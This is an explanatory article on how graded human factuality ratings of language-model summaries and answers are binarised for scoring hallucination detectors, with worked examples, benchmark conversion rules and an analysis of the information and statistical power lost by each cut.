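# Turning graded human factuality judgements into binary labels: what is lost and how the choice of cut affects comparisons

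## What is a graded factuality label, and what does binarising it involve?

Language models write summaries, answers and articles that contain factual errors, which researchers usually call hallucinations. They build automatic systems, called detectors, to find these errors, and test these detectors against human judgement. In a typical test, a language model (the generator) writes many texts, people judge how accurate each one is, and the detector scores each one, with a higher score meaning a greater risk of error. The researchers then report how well the scores agree with the human judgements.

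People often give a text a graded factuality label, which is a judgement on a scale with more than two ordered values, such as 1 to 5. Several of the most common measures of agreement accept only two classes, so researchers binarise the labels by mapping every grade to either "acceptable" or "unacceptable" before they score the factuality detector. They have to decide, for example, which class a text marked 4 out of 5 belongs in.

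*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen detectors that compute their scores in very different ways. Some prompt the generator to rate its confidence, or sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. Others use the probabilities that the generator assigned to its own words, or its internal activations. These differences hardly matter for binarising, because each detector produces one number per text.

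### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Graders of accuracy first need to know what the text should agree with. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, such as the article that a summary condenses, while factual correctness is agreement with the facts of the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a summary that is factually correct but unfaithful: it calls water odorless when the source passage states that water has a smell.

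Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both criteria formally for question answering. Let $R$ be the reference answer, let $c$ be any claim in the model's answer, and read $R \models c$ as "the reference provides enough evidence for $c$". The answer is unfaithful if

$$\text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

and factually incorrect if

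$$\text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and false.}$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reference answer is "George Eliot". A model that answers "George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans" has added a true detail that the reference lacks, so its answer is unfaithful but factually correct. The two verdicts differ here, but under these definitions they often coincide, because an answer that contradicts the reference fails both criteria. The appropriate criterion depends on the task. Valjakka and colleagues note that faithfulness is often the intended target for summaries, whereas many open question-answering benchmarks are meant to measure factual correctness.

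### Four things a grade can record

A grade may record how serious an error is. For example, if a summary of a council meeting gives the vote as 7 to 4 when the minutes have 7 to 3, an annotator might mark it 4 out of 5. The annotator might give a 1 to a summary that says the council rejected a plan it approved. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) uses a three-point scale of this kind, rating errors as mild, moderate or alarming.

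A graded label may instead record what share of the text is wrong. A ten-sentence biography with two false sentences is 20% wrong. That percentage doesn't show how serious the errors are, since the two sentences could misspell a street name or invent a criminal conviction. In *AraHalluEval* (2025), annotators of summaries judge severity and share separately, using a faithfulness rating from 1 to 5 and a "hallucination density" based on the proportion of correct and incorrect facts.

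Other labels record how a claim relates to the evidence. If the source states only that a bridge opened in 1932, it supports the claim that the bridge opened in the 1930s, contradicts the claim that it opened in 1950, and leaves unsettled the claim that it cost four million pounds. People who treat these labels as a graded scale put "not settled" in the middle, which is slightly odd because the claim about the cost is either true or false, not half wrong, and the source doesn't establish which.

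Finally, a grade can record how many annotators objected. If three annotators compare "the minister welcomed the report" with a source in which the minister calls it "useful", and one marks an error, a label of one third records that split. Labels that preserve the proportion of annotators who chose each answer are called soft labels. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) give every character of a text about an image the share of annotators who marked it, so a passage marked by one annotator in three is labelled 0.33. That passage could still contain a large error, because the share doesn't measure the error's size. The other two annotators may have overlooked it, and Bao and colleagues report that even experienced annotators miss hallucinations.

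Real scales often mix the severity of errors with how much of the text is wrong or whether people agree that it is wrong. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) grades each sentence by severity (0 for accurate, 0.5 for minor inaccuracy, 1 for major) and averages the grades over a passage. A passage grade of 0.5 can then mean that every sentence has a minor inaccuracy, or that half the sentences have major inaccuracies and the rest are accurate. Bao and colleagues use what looks like a severity scale, running from "consistent" through "benign" and "questionable" to "unwanted". However, "questionable" covers cases where the verdict may depend on whom you ask, which is closer to a record of disagreement.

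### The label cut and the decision threshold

The table below contains eight invented summaries. The human grade runs from 1 (misleading throughout) to 5 (no error), with 3 for a serious error and 4 for a minor slip.

| Text | Human grade | Class under lenient cut | Class under strict cut | Detector score | Flagged at 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | acceptable | acceptable | 0.10 | no |
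| B | 5 | acceptable | acceptable | 0.20 | no |
| C | 5 | acceptable | acceptable | 0.60 | yes |
| D | 4 | acceptable | unacceptable | 0.30 | no |
| E | 4 | acceptable | unacceptable | 0.40 | no |
| F | 3 | unacceptable | unacceptable | 0.40 | no |
| G | 2 | unacceptable | unacceptable | 0.90 | yes |
| H | 1 | unacceptable | unacceptable | 0.80 | yes |

The label cut, or "the cut", is the point on the human scale that divides the two classes. Here, a lenient cut falls between 3 and 4 and counts only serious flaws as unacceptable, while a strict cut falls between 4 and 5 and counts any flaw as unacceptable. Moving from the lenient cut to the strict one reclassifies D and E as unacceptable, which lowers the share acceptable (the proportion of texts in the acceptable class) from 5/8 to 3/8.

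The decision threshold applies to the detector's own score, and the detector flags any text that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags C, G and H. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would make it flag E and F as well, without changing any human label.

The threshold for binarising the reference labels is easy to confuse with the one for binarising the detector's scores, partly because they can take the same value. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) use a separate symbol for each in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, but set both to 0.5. (Their reference labels come from language models rather than people, but the distinction is the same.) A label threshold of 0.5 is a level of agreement among the labellers, while the meaning of a 0.5 detector score depends on how the developers trained the detector.

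Researchers can tune a decision threshold on data. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) chooses one threshold per method using 100 validation samples excluded from the main test, then keeps it fixed. The label cut can't be tuned this way, because tuning requires the binary labels that the cut produces. The tuned threshold therefore also depends on the cut. In the table, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy (defined below) lies between 0.6 and 0.8 under the lenient cut, and between 0.2 and 0.3 under the strict one.

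When several people grade the same text, or one person grades it sentence by sentence, binarising also needs an aggregation rule to combine the judgements into one label. Suppose three annotators give a summary 5, 5 and 3, and the cut is strict. The summary is acceptable if the rule takes the middle grade, but unacceptable if it takes the lowest grade or the average (4.33).

### The measures

All the calculations here use the lenient cut, and those that need a threshold use 0.55. Unacceptable texts are the "positive" class, the one the detector is meant to detect. The detector then has two true positives ($TP$: G and H), one false positive ($FP$: C), one false negative ($FN$: F) and four true negatives ($TN$: A, B, D and E). The formulas are standard, and *Performance Measures for Binary Classification* (Berrar, 2024) works through most of them on a ten-item example.

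Balanced accuracy is the average of two proportions: the unacceptable texts that the detector flags, and the acceptable texts that it leaves alone.

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{TP}{2\,(TP+FN)} + \frac{TN}{2\,(TN+FP)} = \frac{2}{2 \times 3} + \frac{4}{2 \times 5} \approx 0.73$$

A detector that never flags anything would be right on five out of eight texts, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

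F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unacceptable, with recall, the share of unacceptable texts that the detector flags.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}, \quad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{2}{3}, \quad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{2}{3}$$

So F1 is about 0.67. Because the formula leaves out true negatives, F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. If "acceptable" were the positive class, the same flags would give an F1 of 0.80.

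ROC AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the share of acceptable texts that the detector wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random unacceptable text a worse score than a random acceptable one, with a tie counting as one half.

$$\text{ROC AUC} = P(s_U > s_A) + \frac{1}{2}P(s_U = s_A)$$

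Here $s_U$ and $s_A$ are the two detector scores. Three unacceptable and five acceptable texts make 15 pairs. The detector ranks G and H correctly against all five acceptable texts, for 10 points. It ranks F correctly against A, B and D, ties it with E and ranks it wrongly against C, for 3.5 points. The total is 13.5 out of 15, or 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. *TRUE* (2022), which standardises eleven datasets for testing detectors, reports ROC AUC because this measure doesn't require choosing a decision threshold.

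Applying the same count to texts from only two levels of the human scale gives a level-pair AUC. Between grades 4 and 3 it is 0.75, because F ranks above D and ties with E. For detectors that output only yes or no, the area under the ROC curve equals the balanced accuracy, according to *Metrics and scoring* in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn.

The area under the precision-recall curve also sweeps through all the thresholds. The usual estimate, average precision, adds up the precision $P_n$ at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall since the previous one:

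$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})P_n = \frac{1}{3}\times 1 + \frac{1}{3}\times 1 + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{3}{5} \approx 0.87$$

As the threshold falls, the detector flags G and then H with perfect precision. It flags C next, which adds no recall. At 0.40 it flags E and F together, bringing the total to five flagged texts, three of them unacceptable. The chance level of this measure is the share of positives, which is 3/8 in the table. Raw values are therefore hard to compare across datasets, or even within one. On the sentences that Manakul and colleagues collected, random guessing scores 72.96 out of 100 at finding non-factual sentences and 27.04 at finding factual ones, because about 73% of the sentences are non-factual. The value also depends on how it is estimated. Berrar's ten items give 0.835 by the sum above and 0.648 by one way of joining the points with straight lines.

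Correlation coefficients use the grades as they stand. Pearson correlation measures how closely the grades $x_i$ and the detector scores $y_i$ follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, and tied items share the average of their ranks. For the eight texts Pearson gives −0.78 and Spearman −0.71. The signs are negative only because a high grade is good and a high detector score is bad; reversing either scale makes them positive. Pearson treats the step from 5 to 4 as equal to the step from 2 to 1, which is a real assumption about how annotators use the scale. Spearman uses only the order. Neither exists when all the grades are equal. Vázquez and colleagues, who compute Spearman within each text across its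 characters, meet this case whenever the annotators marked nothing, and there they check only whether the detector also marked nothing.

| Measure | Lenient cut | Strict cut | Needs a label cut? | Needs a decision threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.73 | 0.53 | yes | yes |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| ROC AUC | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Average precision | 0.87 | 0.89 | yes | no |
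| Pearson correlation | −0.78 | −0.78 | no | no |
| Spearman correlation | −0.71 | −0.71 | no | no |

ROC AUC needs no decision threshold, but it does depend on the cut applied to the human grades. In the table, it drops by 0.10 when the cut moves, though the detector's scores are identical in both columns. A measure can also need a decision threshold but no cut, although none of the six is of this kind. An example is the average human grade of the texts the detector leaves unflagged, which is 4.2 here, compared with 2.7 for the texts it flags.

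## What rules have benchmarks used to turn grades into two classes?

Most benchmarks for factuality detectors reuse human judgements from earlier projects, each with its own scale, so their builders need a conversion rule for every dataset. Later benchmarks followed the example of two collections from 2022. *TRUE* converts its eleven datasets to yes-or-no labels, partly because such labels are easier to standardise across tasks. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) does the same for six datasets of summaries. The table gives their main rules and a revised rule for one dataset, Polytope, from *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which used an early version of SummaC.

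| Dataset | What annotators recorded | Converted by | Acceptable if | Texts | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | consistency from 1 to 5 | *TRUE* | all experts gave 5 | 1,600 | 81.6% |
| SummEval | the same | Laban and colleagues | all annotators gave 5 | 1,700 | 90.6% |
| FRANK | type of error in each sentence | *TRUE* | a majority passed each sentence | 671 | 33.2% |
| FRANK | the same | Laban and colleagues | a majority found no error in the summary | 2,246 | 33.2% |
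| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail news | yes or no for each sentence | *TRUE* | a majority passed each sentence | 235 | 48.1% |
| QAGS, XSum news | the same | *TRUE* | the same | 239 | 48.5% |
| XSumFaith | hallucinated words, by type | *TRUE* | a majority found no hallucination | 2,500 | 10.2% |
| XSumFaith | the same | Laban and colleagues | no hallucination of either type | 2,500 | 10.2% |
| Polytope | eight error types, with severity | Laban and colleagues | none of five "accuracy" errors | 1,268 | 6.6% |
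| Polytope | the same | Fabbri, Wu and colleagues | as above, but omissions and additions allowed | 634 | 87.2% |
| BEGIN | five relations to a source passage | *TRUE* | the passage entails the sentence | 836 | 33.7% |
| FEVER | supported, refuted or not enough information | *TRUE* | supported | 18,209 | 35.1% |

Almost all of these cuts are strict. For example, a SummEval summary graded 5, 5 and 4 gets the same label as one graded 1, 1 and 1.

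Where annotators chose between categories, the rule has to assign the middle ones to a class. In FEVER, a set of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia, *TRUE* groups "not enough information" with "refuted" as unacceptable. In BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies that should be based on a given passage, the unacceptable class includes off-topic and generic replies as well as contradictions and invented content, so "That sounds like fun" could be put in the same class as a false date. This slightly conflicts with the definition of consistency in *TRUE*, which covers only factual information and excludes opinions and chit-chat.

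In XSumFaith, which *TRUE* calls MNBM, annotators marked words that distort the article and words that add information to it. Laban and colleagues count both as inconsistent. Although an addition can be true, they reason that most additions in this dataset are false.

Polytope shows the largest effect in the table because the SummaC rule counts omissions and additions as errors. The rule ignores the severity level that the original annotators gave each error, so the effect does not come from how serious an error must be. A summary can leave out an important point, or copy a needless one from the article, and still agree with its source. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues found that these summaries were largely extracts from the article and relabelled them as consistent. The human annotations did not change, but on their validation set of 634 summaries, a share of 6.6% would mean about 42 consistent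 summaries, while 87.2% means about 553.

### SummEval: one rule and two shares

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected grades for 1,600 summaries, produced by running 16 models on 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers graded each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. As *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) points out, the dataset contains these individual opinions but no single correct grade for each summary. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) averages the three experts' consistency grades and keeps the average as a number rather than converting it to a binary label.

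The two benchmarks instead count a summary as consistent only if every annotator gave it a 5. *TRUE* specifies the expert annotators, and Laban and colleagues refer to three annotators. Yet *TRUE* reports 81.6% of 1,600 summaries as consistent, leaving about 294 inconsistent, while Laban and colleagues report 90.6% of 1,700, leaving about 160.

The 100 extra summaries can't explain the gap. Even if all of them were consistent, adding them to the counts in *TRUE* would raise the share only to 82.7%, and adding summaries can't reduce the number of failures from 294 to 160. Counting the crowd workers as well as the experts wouldn't explain it either, because eight people are less likely than three to all give a 5.

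It's also possible that 90.6% describes only half the data. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues repeat the figure and say their shares are for the validation set of 850 summaries. That would mean about 80 failures in the validation half. If the 1,600 summaries are among the 1,700, the test half would need at least 214 failures, or 25%. But Laban and colleagues split the data by odd and even position, and report that the two halves have a similar class balance.

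So either the two benchmarks used different rules or different grades, or at least one reported the result incorrectly. Later work doesn't explain the difference. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, restate the all-5s rule for SummaC without mentioning the discrepancy. The number of models also varies, with 16 in the original annotations, 17 in the count by Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, and 23 in the count by Laban and colleagues. The *SummaC* code repository includes the loader that builds the labels, so users can at least recount them and report which version they used. The choice matters because the unacceptable class makes up 18.4% of the texts in one version and 9.4% in the other.

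*Rating Roulette* (2025) uses SummaC's labels to test language models as judges, and codes an inconsistent summary as 1. An example in the *SummaC* repository uses the opposite coding, with 0 for a summary that contains an error. Mixing the two codings would make a good detector look terrible.

### FRANK: a majority per sentence or per summary

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) criticises earlier work for labelling summaries of any length as either factual or not. FRANK's annotators therefore recorded which type of error, if any, each sentence contained. Both 2022 benchmarks then reduced these annotations to two classes.

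*TRUE* and Laban et al. describe different rules for combining annotators' judgements. *TRUE* takes the majority verdict on each sentence and passes the summary if every sentence passes. Laban et al. pass a summary if a majority of annotators found no error in it. Suppose a summary has three sentences and each of three annotators objects to a different one. Every sentence then has two votes in its favour, so the summary passes under the first rule. It fails under the second because all three annotators found an error.

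Any summary that passes the per-summary rule also passes the per-sentence rule, because if two of the three annotators found no error anywhere, every sentence has at least two votes in its favour. The share of summaries acceptable under the per-summary rule should therefore be equal or lower.

In fact the shares are equal. *TRUE* reports 33.2% of 671 summaries, and Fabbri, Wu and colleagues give the same share for SummaC's validation set, which also has 671 summaries, so both counts are 223. If these are the same 671 texts, the two rules must give the same label to every one, because any summary that passes the stricter rule also passes the other. Either no summary had its objections scattered as in the example, or the benchmarks used the same labels and described them differently. The first possibility is more plausible than it may look, because scattered objections require at least two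 sentences, and XSum summaries, which make up part of FRANK, nearly always have only one.

### AggreFact and LLM-AggreFact

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, built a larger collection, AggreFact, from nine datasets. They took the SummEval, FRANK, XSumFaith and FactCC data directly from SummaC, so the puzzle about the SummEval labels applies to AggreFact too. They dropped one SummaC dataset, CoGenSumm, because its original task was to rank pairs of summaries, both of which can be consistent. They also counted Polytope summaries with addition, omission or duplication errors as consistent.

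Merging the datasets revealed 100 summaries with opposite labels in different datasets. Of these conflicts, 98 were between FRANK and XSumFaith, and two were between FRANK and SummEval. Tang and colleagues resolved them by hand. The conflicts show that a summary's binary label can depend on which dataset it comes from. The conversion rules may not be the cause, since the datasets also had different annotators.

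Three of the same researchers later released LLM-AggreFact (2024), which adds datasets of answers to questions and of claims with cited evidence. Zhang and colleagues list the conversion rule for each dataset in the two collections. The table shows some of the rules for datasets whose original annotations are more detailed than a yes-or-no judgement of the whole text.

| Dataset | What annotators recorded | Acceptable if |
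|---|---|---|
| CLIFF | words or passages with a factual error | no such passage |
| Goyal'21 | passages with a factual error, by type | no such passage |
| TofuEval | yes or no for each sentence of a summary | every sentence passes |
| WiCE | support for each part of a claim | the evidence supports every part |
| LFQA | each sentence supported, partially supported or not supported | supported |
| FactCheck | each statement supported, partially supported, refuted or irrelevant | fully supported |
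| ExpertQA | degree of support for each claim | complete support |
| RAGTruth | hallucinated passages in a response | no hallucination in the claim |

Under this rule, partial support is always unacceptable. That is easy to defend if the label is meant to show whether everything in the text has support, but harder if a user wants to know whether the text is misleading. An answer that correctly names a bridge's architect but adds an opening date missing from its source gets the same label as an answer that names the wrong architect. FaithBench's "benign" class raises the same difficulty, which a later section discusses.

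The unit of judgement also varies. LLM-AggreFact splits RAGTruth's responses into separate claims and labels each one. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) keep the responses whole and call a response hallucinated if annotators flagged any passage in it. This makes 943 of the 2,675 responses in their test set hallucinated, which leaves 65% acceptable. A long response with one flagged passage counts as one unacceptable item, whereas splitting it into claims could produce one unacceptable item and several acceptable ones.

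Liu and colleagues also exclude some awkward cases instead of assigning them to a class. One of their datasets, FAVABench, has 460 responses annotated for several types of factual error. To test detectors on statements that contradict known facts, they label 224 responses with such errors as positive and 153 responses with no factual error as negative. They exclude the other 83, whose only errors are fabricated, unverifiable or overstated claims. The acceptable share is therefore 41%. It would have been 51% if they had counted those 83 as negatives because they lack the target error.

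### Why long texts fail more often

Many of these rules pass a text only if every sentence passes. Under such a rule the label depends on how long the text is as well as on how accurate its sentences are. If each of $n$ sentences is sound with probability $p$, and errors occur independently, then

$$P(\text{text passes}) = p^n$$

If each sentence has a probability $p = 0.98$ of being sound, a three-sentence text passes 94% of the time ($0.98^3$) and a 20-sentence text passes 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$). The difference comes only from length. For the longer text to pass as often as the shorter one, each of its sentences would need to be 99.7% likely to be sound.

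Errors in real texts aren't independent. A generator that misreads its source may make several related mistakes in one summary and none in the next. The effect of this clustering has limits, which hold for any pattern of errors:

$$1 - n(1-p) \;\le\; P(\text{text passes}) \;\le\; p$$

If a text fails when any of its sentences is faulty, the number of texts that pass depends on how the errors are spread. For example, 100 texts of 20 sentences each might contain 40 faulty sentences in total. If each faulty sentence is in a different text, 60 texts pass. If the faulty sentences fill two texts, 98 pass. The formula $p^n$, which assumes errors are independent, gives about 67 ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). This is fairly close to the bottom of the range, so $p^n$ probably overstates the effect of length when errors cluster.

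Summaries in existing benchmarks vary enough in length to affect how many pass. According to Zhang and colleagues, SummEval summaries average 3.2 sentences, while summaries of US government reports in another benchmark, DiverSumm, average 15. If each sentence had a 98% chance of being accurate and errors were independent, about 94% of the SummEval summaries and 74% of the government report summaries would pass. A difference in the share of acceptable summaries between two such datasets is therefore weak evidence about which generators were more accurate.

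DiverSumm's strict cut also discards how much of a summary is consistent. Summaries of government reports were originally graded by the percentage of consistent sentences, averaged over annotators. DiverSumm labels a summary faithful only if a majority of annotators gave it 100%, so a summary with 14 consistent sentences out of 15 gets the same label as one with none.

Lowering the required percentage still leaves the rule dependent on length. Suppose at least 90% of sentences must be sound, and each sentence has a 98% chance of being sound. A 20-sentence text can contain up to two faulty sentences, so it passes 99% of the time. A three-sentence text can't contain any, so it passes only 94% of the time.

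The same arithmetic applies within a sentence. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, checked machine-written biographies in English and Chinese against Wikipedia. They called a sentence factual only if the article supported every fact in it, and they also labelled sentences that state a single fact. Their chance-level scores for finding factual items, which roughly equal the share of such items, are 11% for ordinary sentences and 52% for single-fact sentences. If each fact independently had a 52% chance of support, a sentence with three facts would be called factual 14% of the time and one with four facts 7% of the time. The observed 11% is between these two figures, though the single-fact sentences may differ from the others in more than length.

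Annotators' mistakes build up in the same way. If an annotator wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, about a third of error-free 20-sentence texts will fail. Annotators also miss errors, and they have more chances to do so in a long text.

### Do whole-text labels follow the strict rule?

A benchmark that has annotators judge a whole summary at once relies on them to check every sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people often accept a summary if most of it is right. They had five language models judge each sentence as faithful or not, then combined the verdicts for each summary by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum is 0 if any sentence fails, which corresponds to the strict rule, and the mean is the share of sentences that pass. They measured which one correlated better with the benchmark's label for the whole summary.

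The mean did better for all five models on two benchmarks, HaluEval and the part of LLM-AggreFact that isn't based on CNN/DailyMail. It did better for three of the five on the other two, DiverSumm and the CNN/DailyMail part. Zhang and colleagues conclude that human labels behave more like an average than the strict rule.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. HaluEval treats published summaries as faithful and versions that ChatGPT deliberately distorted as unfaithful, so its labels don't come from people grading summaries. The minimum and the mean can differ only on summaries that mix sound and faulty sentences, and a manual check of 25 summaries from the part of LLM-AggreFact with a clear result found that only 4% were mixed. DiverSumm is a better test because 72% of its checked summaries were mixed, and the result there was three to two.

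The manual review of suspicious cases is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence.

 

Such cases made up 2% of the "faithful" summaries in the CNN/DailyMail part and 7% in DiverSumm. An annotator reread the flagged sentences and confirmed an error in 10 of 13 from CNN/DailyMail and 5 of 10 from DiverSumm. One of the confirmed errors is in a SummEval summary that had passed the all-5s rule. The summary says that Barcelona are six points clear, whereas the article says that their manager is six games away from winning the title.

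## How much information does one cut remove?

Even a binary label that follows its rule perfectly leaves out part of what the annotators recorded. The SelfCheckGPT data can be used to measure this loss because Manakul and colleagues report how many sentences received each grade. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, and annotators graded all 1,908 sentences. A "major inaccurate" sentence is pure invention, unrelated to the topic. A "minor inaccurate" sentence contains some false information but stays on topic, such as one that gives the right person the wrong nationality. Two people graded 201 of the sentences, and the worse grade was used where they disagreed.

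| Grade | Sentences | Share | Strict cut | Lenient cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate | 516 | 27.0% | acceptable | acceptable |
| minor inaccurate | 631 | 33.1% | unacceptable | acceptable |
| major inaccurate | 761 | 39.9% | unacceptable | unacceptable |

Manakul and colleagues use the strict cut for their main test. They also test detectors on major inaccuracies alone, after removing the entirely invented passages, which leaves 1,632 sentences. The lenient cut in the table keeps all 1,908 sentences so both cuts apply to the same data.

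### Bits per label

Entropy measures how much information a label carries on average. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share $p_i$ of the sentences has grade $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For the three grades and the two cuts this gives

$$H_{\text{grades}} = 0.529 + 0.528 + 0.510 \approx 1.57$$

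$$H_{\text{strict}} \approx 0.84, \qquad H_{\text{lenient}} \approx 0.97$$

The strict cut therefore removes 46% of the information in the grades, and the lenient cut removes 38%. The loss equals the entropy within the merged class multiplied by that class's share of the sentences. Under the strict cut, 73.0% of the sentences are unacceptable, and telling minor from major among them takes 0.994 bits per sentence. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.725 bits, the difference between 1.567 and 0.842.

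All of this loss falls on the flawed sentences, because the strict cut leaves the accurate ones in their own class. The grade "minor inaccurate" has a probability of 0.331, so learning that a sentence has it provides $-\log_2 0.331 \approx 1.60$ bits. The strict cut merges that grade into the class "unacceptable", which has a probability of 0.730 and provides only 0.45 bits. Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021), in *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, prove that a merged category is always less informative than any of its parts because it is more probable.

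No later processing can restore the loss. Let $T$ be the true state of a sentence, $G$ its grade and $B$ the binary label computed from the grade. Write $I(T;G)$ for the number of bits that the grade provides about the true state. Then

$$I(T;B) \le I(T;G)$$

By the data processing inequality, nothing computed from $B$ alone can contain more information about the original grades than $B$ does. Someone who receives only the strict labels knows that 1,392 sentences are unacceptable. The best guess for each of them is "major", which is right 55% of the time. A person or a language model could reread and regrade the sentences, but the added information would come from the text, not the labels.

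Storing a second binary label, made with the other cut, recovers the lost information. A sentence that fails the strict cut but passes the lenient one must have been graded a minor inaccuracy, so the two labels together recover all three grades. In general, a scale with $k$ levels needs $k-1$ cuts to preserve every grade.

Entropy has a serious weakness as a measure of loss because it ignores what the information is about. If annotators also tossed a coin for each sentence and wrote down the result, the entropy of their records would rise by one bit per sentence. Entropy also ignores the order of the grades, and it is higher when the labels are more evenly split. A binary label can hold at most 1 bit, and only when half the items are acceptable. The two published versions of the SummEval labels, with 81.6% and 90.6% acceptable, carry 0.69 and 0.45 bits, but the higher figure doesn't make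 the first version more accurate.

### Pairs that a detector can rank

Counting pairs of sentences takes the order of the grades into account. Two sentences with different grades form a comparable pair, because the grades establish which is worse and a detector can get the order right or wrong. The SelfCheckGPT data contain three kinds of comparable pair.

| Pair | Number | Kept by strict cut? | Kept by lenient cut? |
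|---|---|---|---|
| accurate and minor | 516 × 631 = 325,596 | yes | no |
| accurate and major | 516 × 761 = 392,676 | yes | yes |
| minor and major | 631 × 761 = 480,191 | no | yes |
| All comparable pairs | 1,198,463 | 718,272 | 872,867 |

The strict cut discards 40% of the pairs and the lenient cut 27%. The discarded pairs don't affect ROC AUC, which counts only pairs from opposite classes. Under the strict cut, a detector's ROC AUC therefore doesn't depend on whether it scores the major inaccuracy above the minor one in any of the 480,191 pairs that contain one of each.

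Finer scales have more to lose. If a five-point scale has equal numbers at every grade, a cut next to the top or bottom grade discards 60% of the comparable pairs, and a cut one step further in discards 40%. On a scale so fine that no two texts tie, a share

$$1 - 2p(1-p)$$

of the pairs disappears, where $p$ is the share acceptable. That is half of them at best, and 70% when 81.6% of the texts are acceptable.

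The count gives every pair equal weight, although confusing an accurate sentence with a wholly invented one is a much worse mistake than confusing it with a slightly wrong one. Each sentence also appears in more than a thousand pairs, so losing 40% of the pairs isn't equivalent to losing 40% of the sentences. Expressing the loss as a number of sentences requires knowing what the labels will be used to detect.

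### What the cut costs in sample size

Statisticians usually describe the loss in terms of power, the probability that a test detects a relationship that exists. Suppose accuracy is a continuous variable $X$, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector's score $Y$, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has correlation $r$ with $X$, and its average increases linearly with $X$. Cutting $X$ at $c$ replaces it with a binary label $B$ that equals 1 above $c$ and 0 below it.

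Because $Y$ depends on $X$ through the straight line $rX$, its covariance with $B$ is $r$ times the covariance of $X$ with $B$:

$$\text{cov}(B,Y) = r\int_c^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,dx = r\,\phi(c)$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve. The integral is simple because the slope of $\phi(x)$ is $-x\phi(x)$. The standard deviation of a binary label is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of items in either class. Dividing the covariance by it gives the new correlation:

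$$r_{\text{binary}} = r \times \frac{\phi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) gives this factor, though the journal first printed the formula with an error and later corrected it. At the median it is $0.399/0.5 \approx 0.80$. The evidence in a test of a small correlation grows roughly as $r\sqrt{n}$, so multiplying $r$ by 0.80 is about the same as keeping $0.80^2$, or 64%, of the $n$ items and discarding the other 36%.

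| Larger class | Example | Factor | Equivalent share of sample kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | cut at the median | 0.80 | 64% |
| 60.1% | SelfCheckGPT, lenient cut | 0.79 | 62% |
| 73.0% | SelfCheckGPT, strict cut | 0.74 | 55% |
| 81.6% | SummEval labels in *TRUE* | 0.69 | 47% |
| 90.6% | SummEval labels in SummaC | 0.57 | 33% |
| 93.4% | Polytope labels in SummaC | 0.52 | 27% |

Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.50 between a detector's scores and the underlying accuracy would fall to 0.40 after a median split, 0.34 after the 81.6% split and 0.29 after the 90.6% split.

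In Cohen's example, a study of 80 cases with a true correlation of 0.30 has a 78% chance of finding the relationship on the full scale and a 57% chance after a split at the mean. The full scale would need only 50 cases to reach 57%, so the split is equivalent to losing 30 of the 80. Cohen puts the usual loss at 38% of cases. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, put it at 36%, based on a study of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.40. Both use the same factor, and the small difference comes from calculating power for particular examples.

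They also draw one sample of 50 from that population to show what a researcher would see. The correlation in the sample was 0.30 (p = 0.03). After a median split it fell to 0.21 (p = 0.15), so a relationship that exists in the population was no longer statistically significant.

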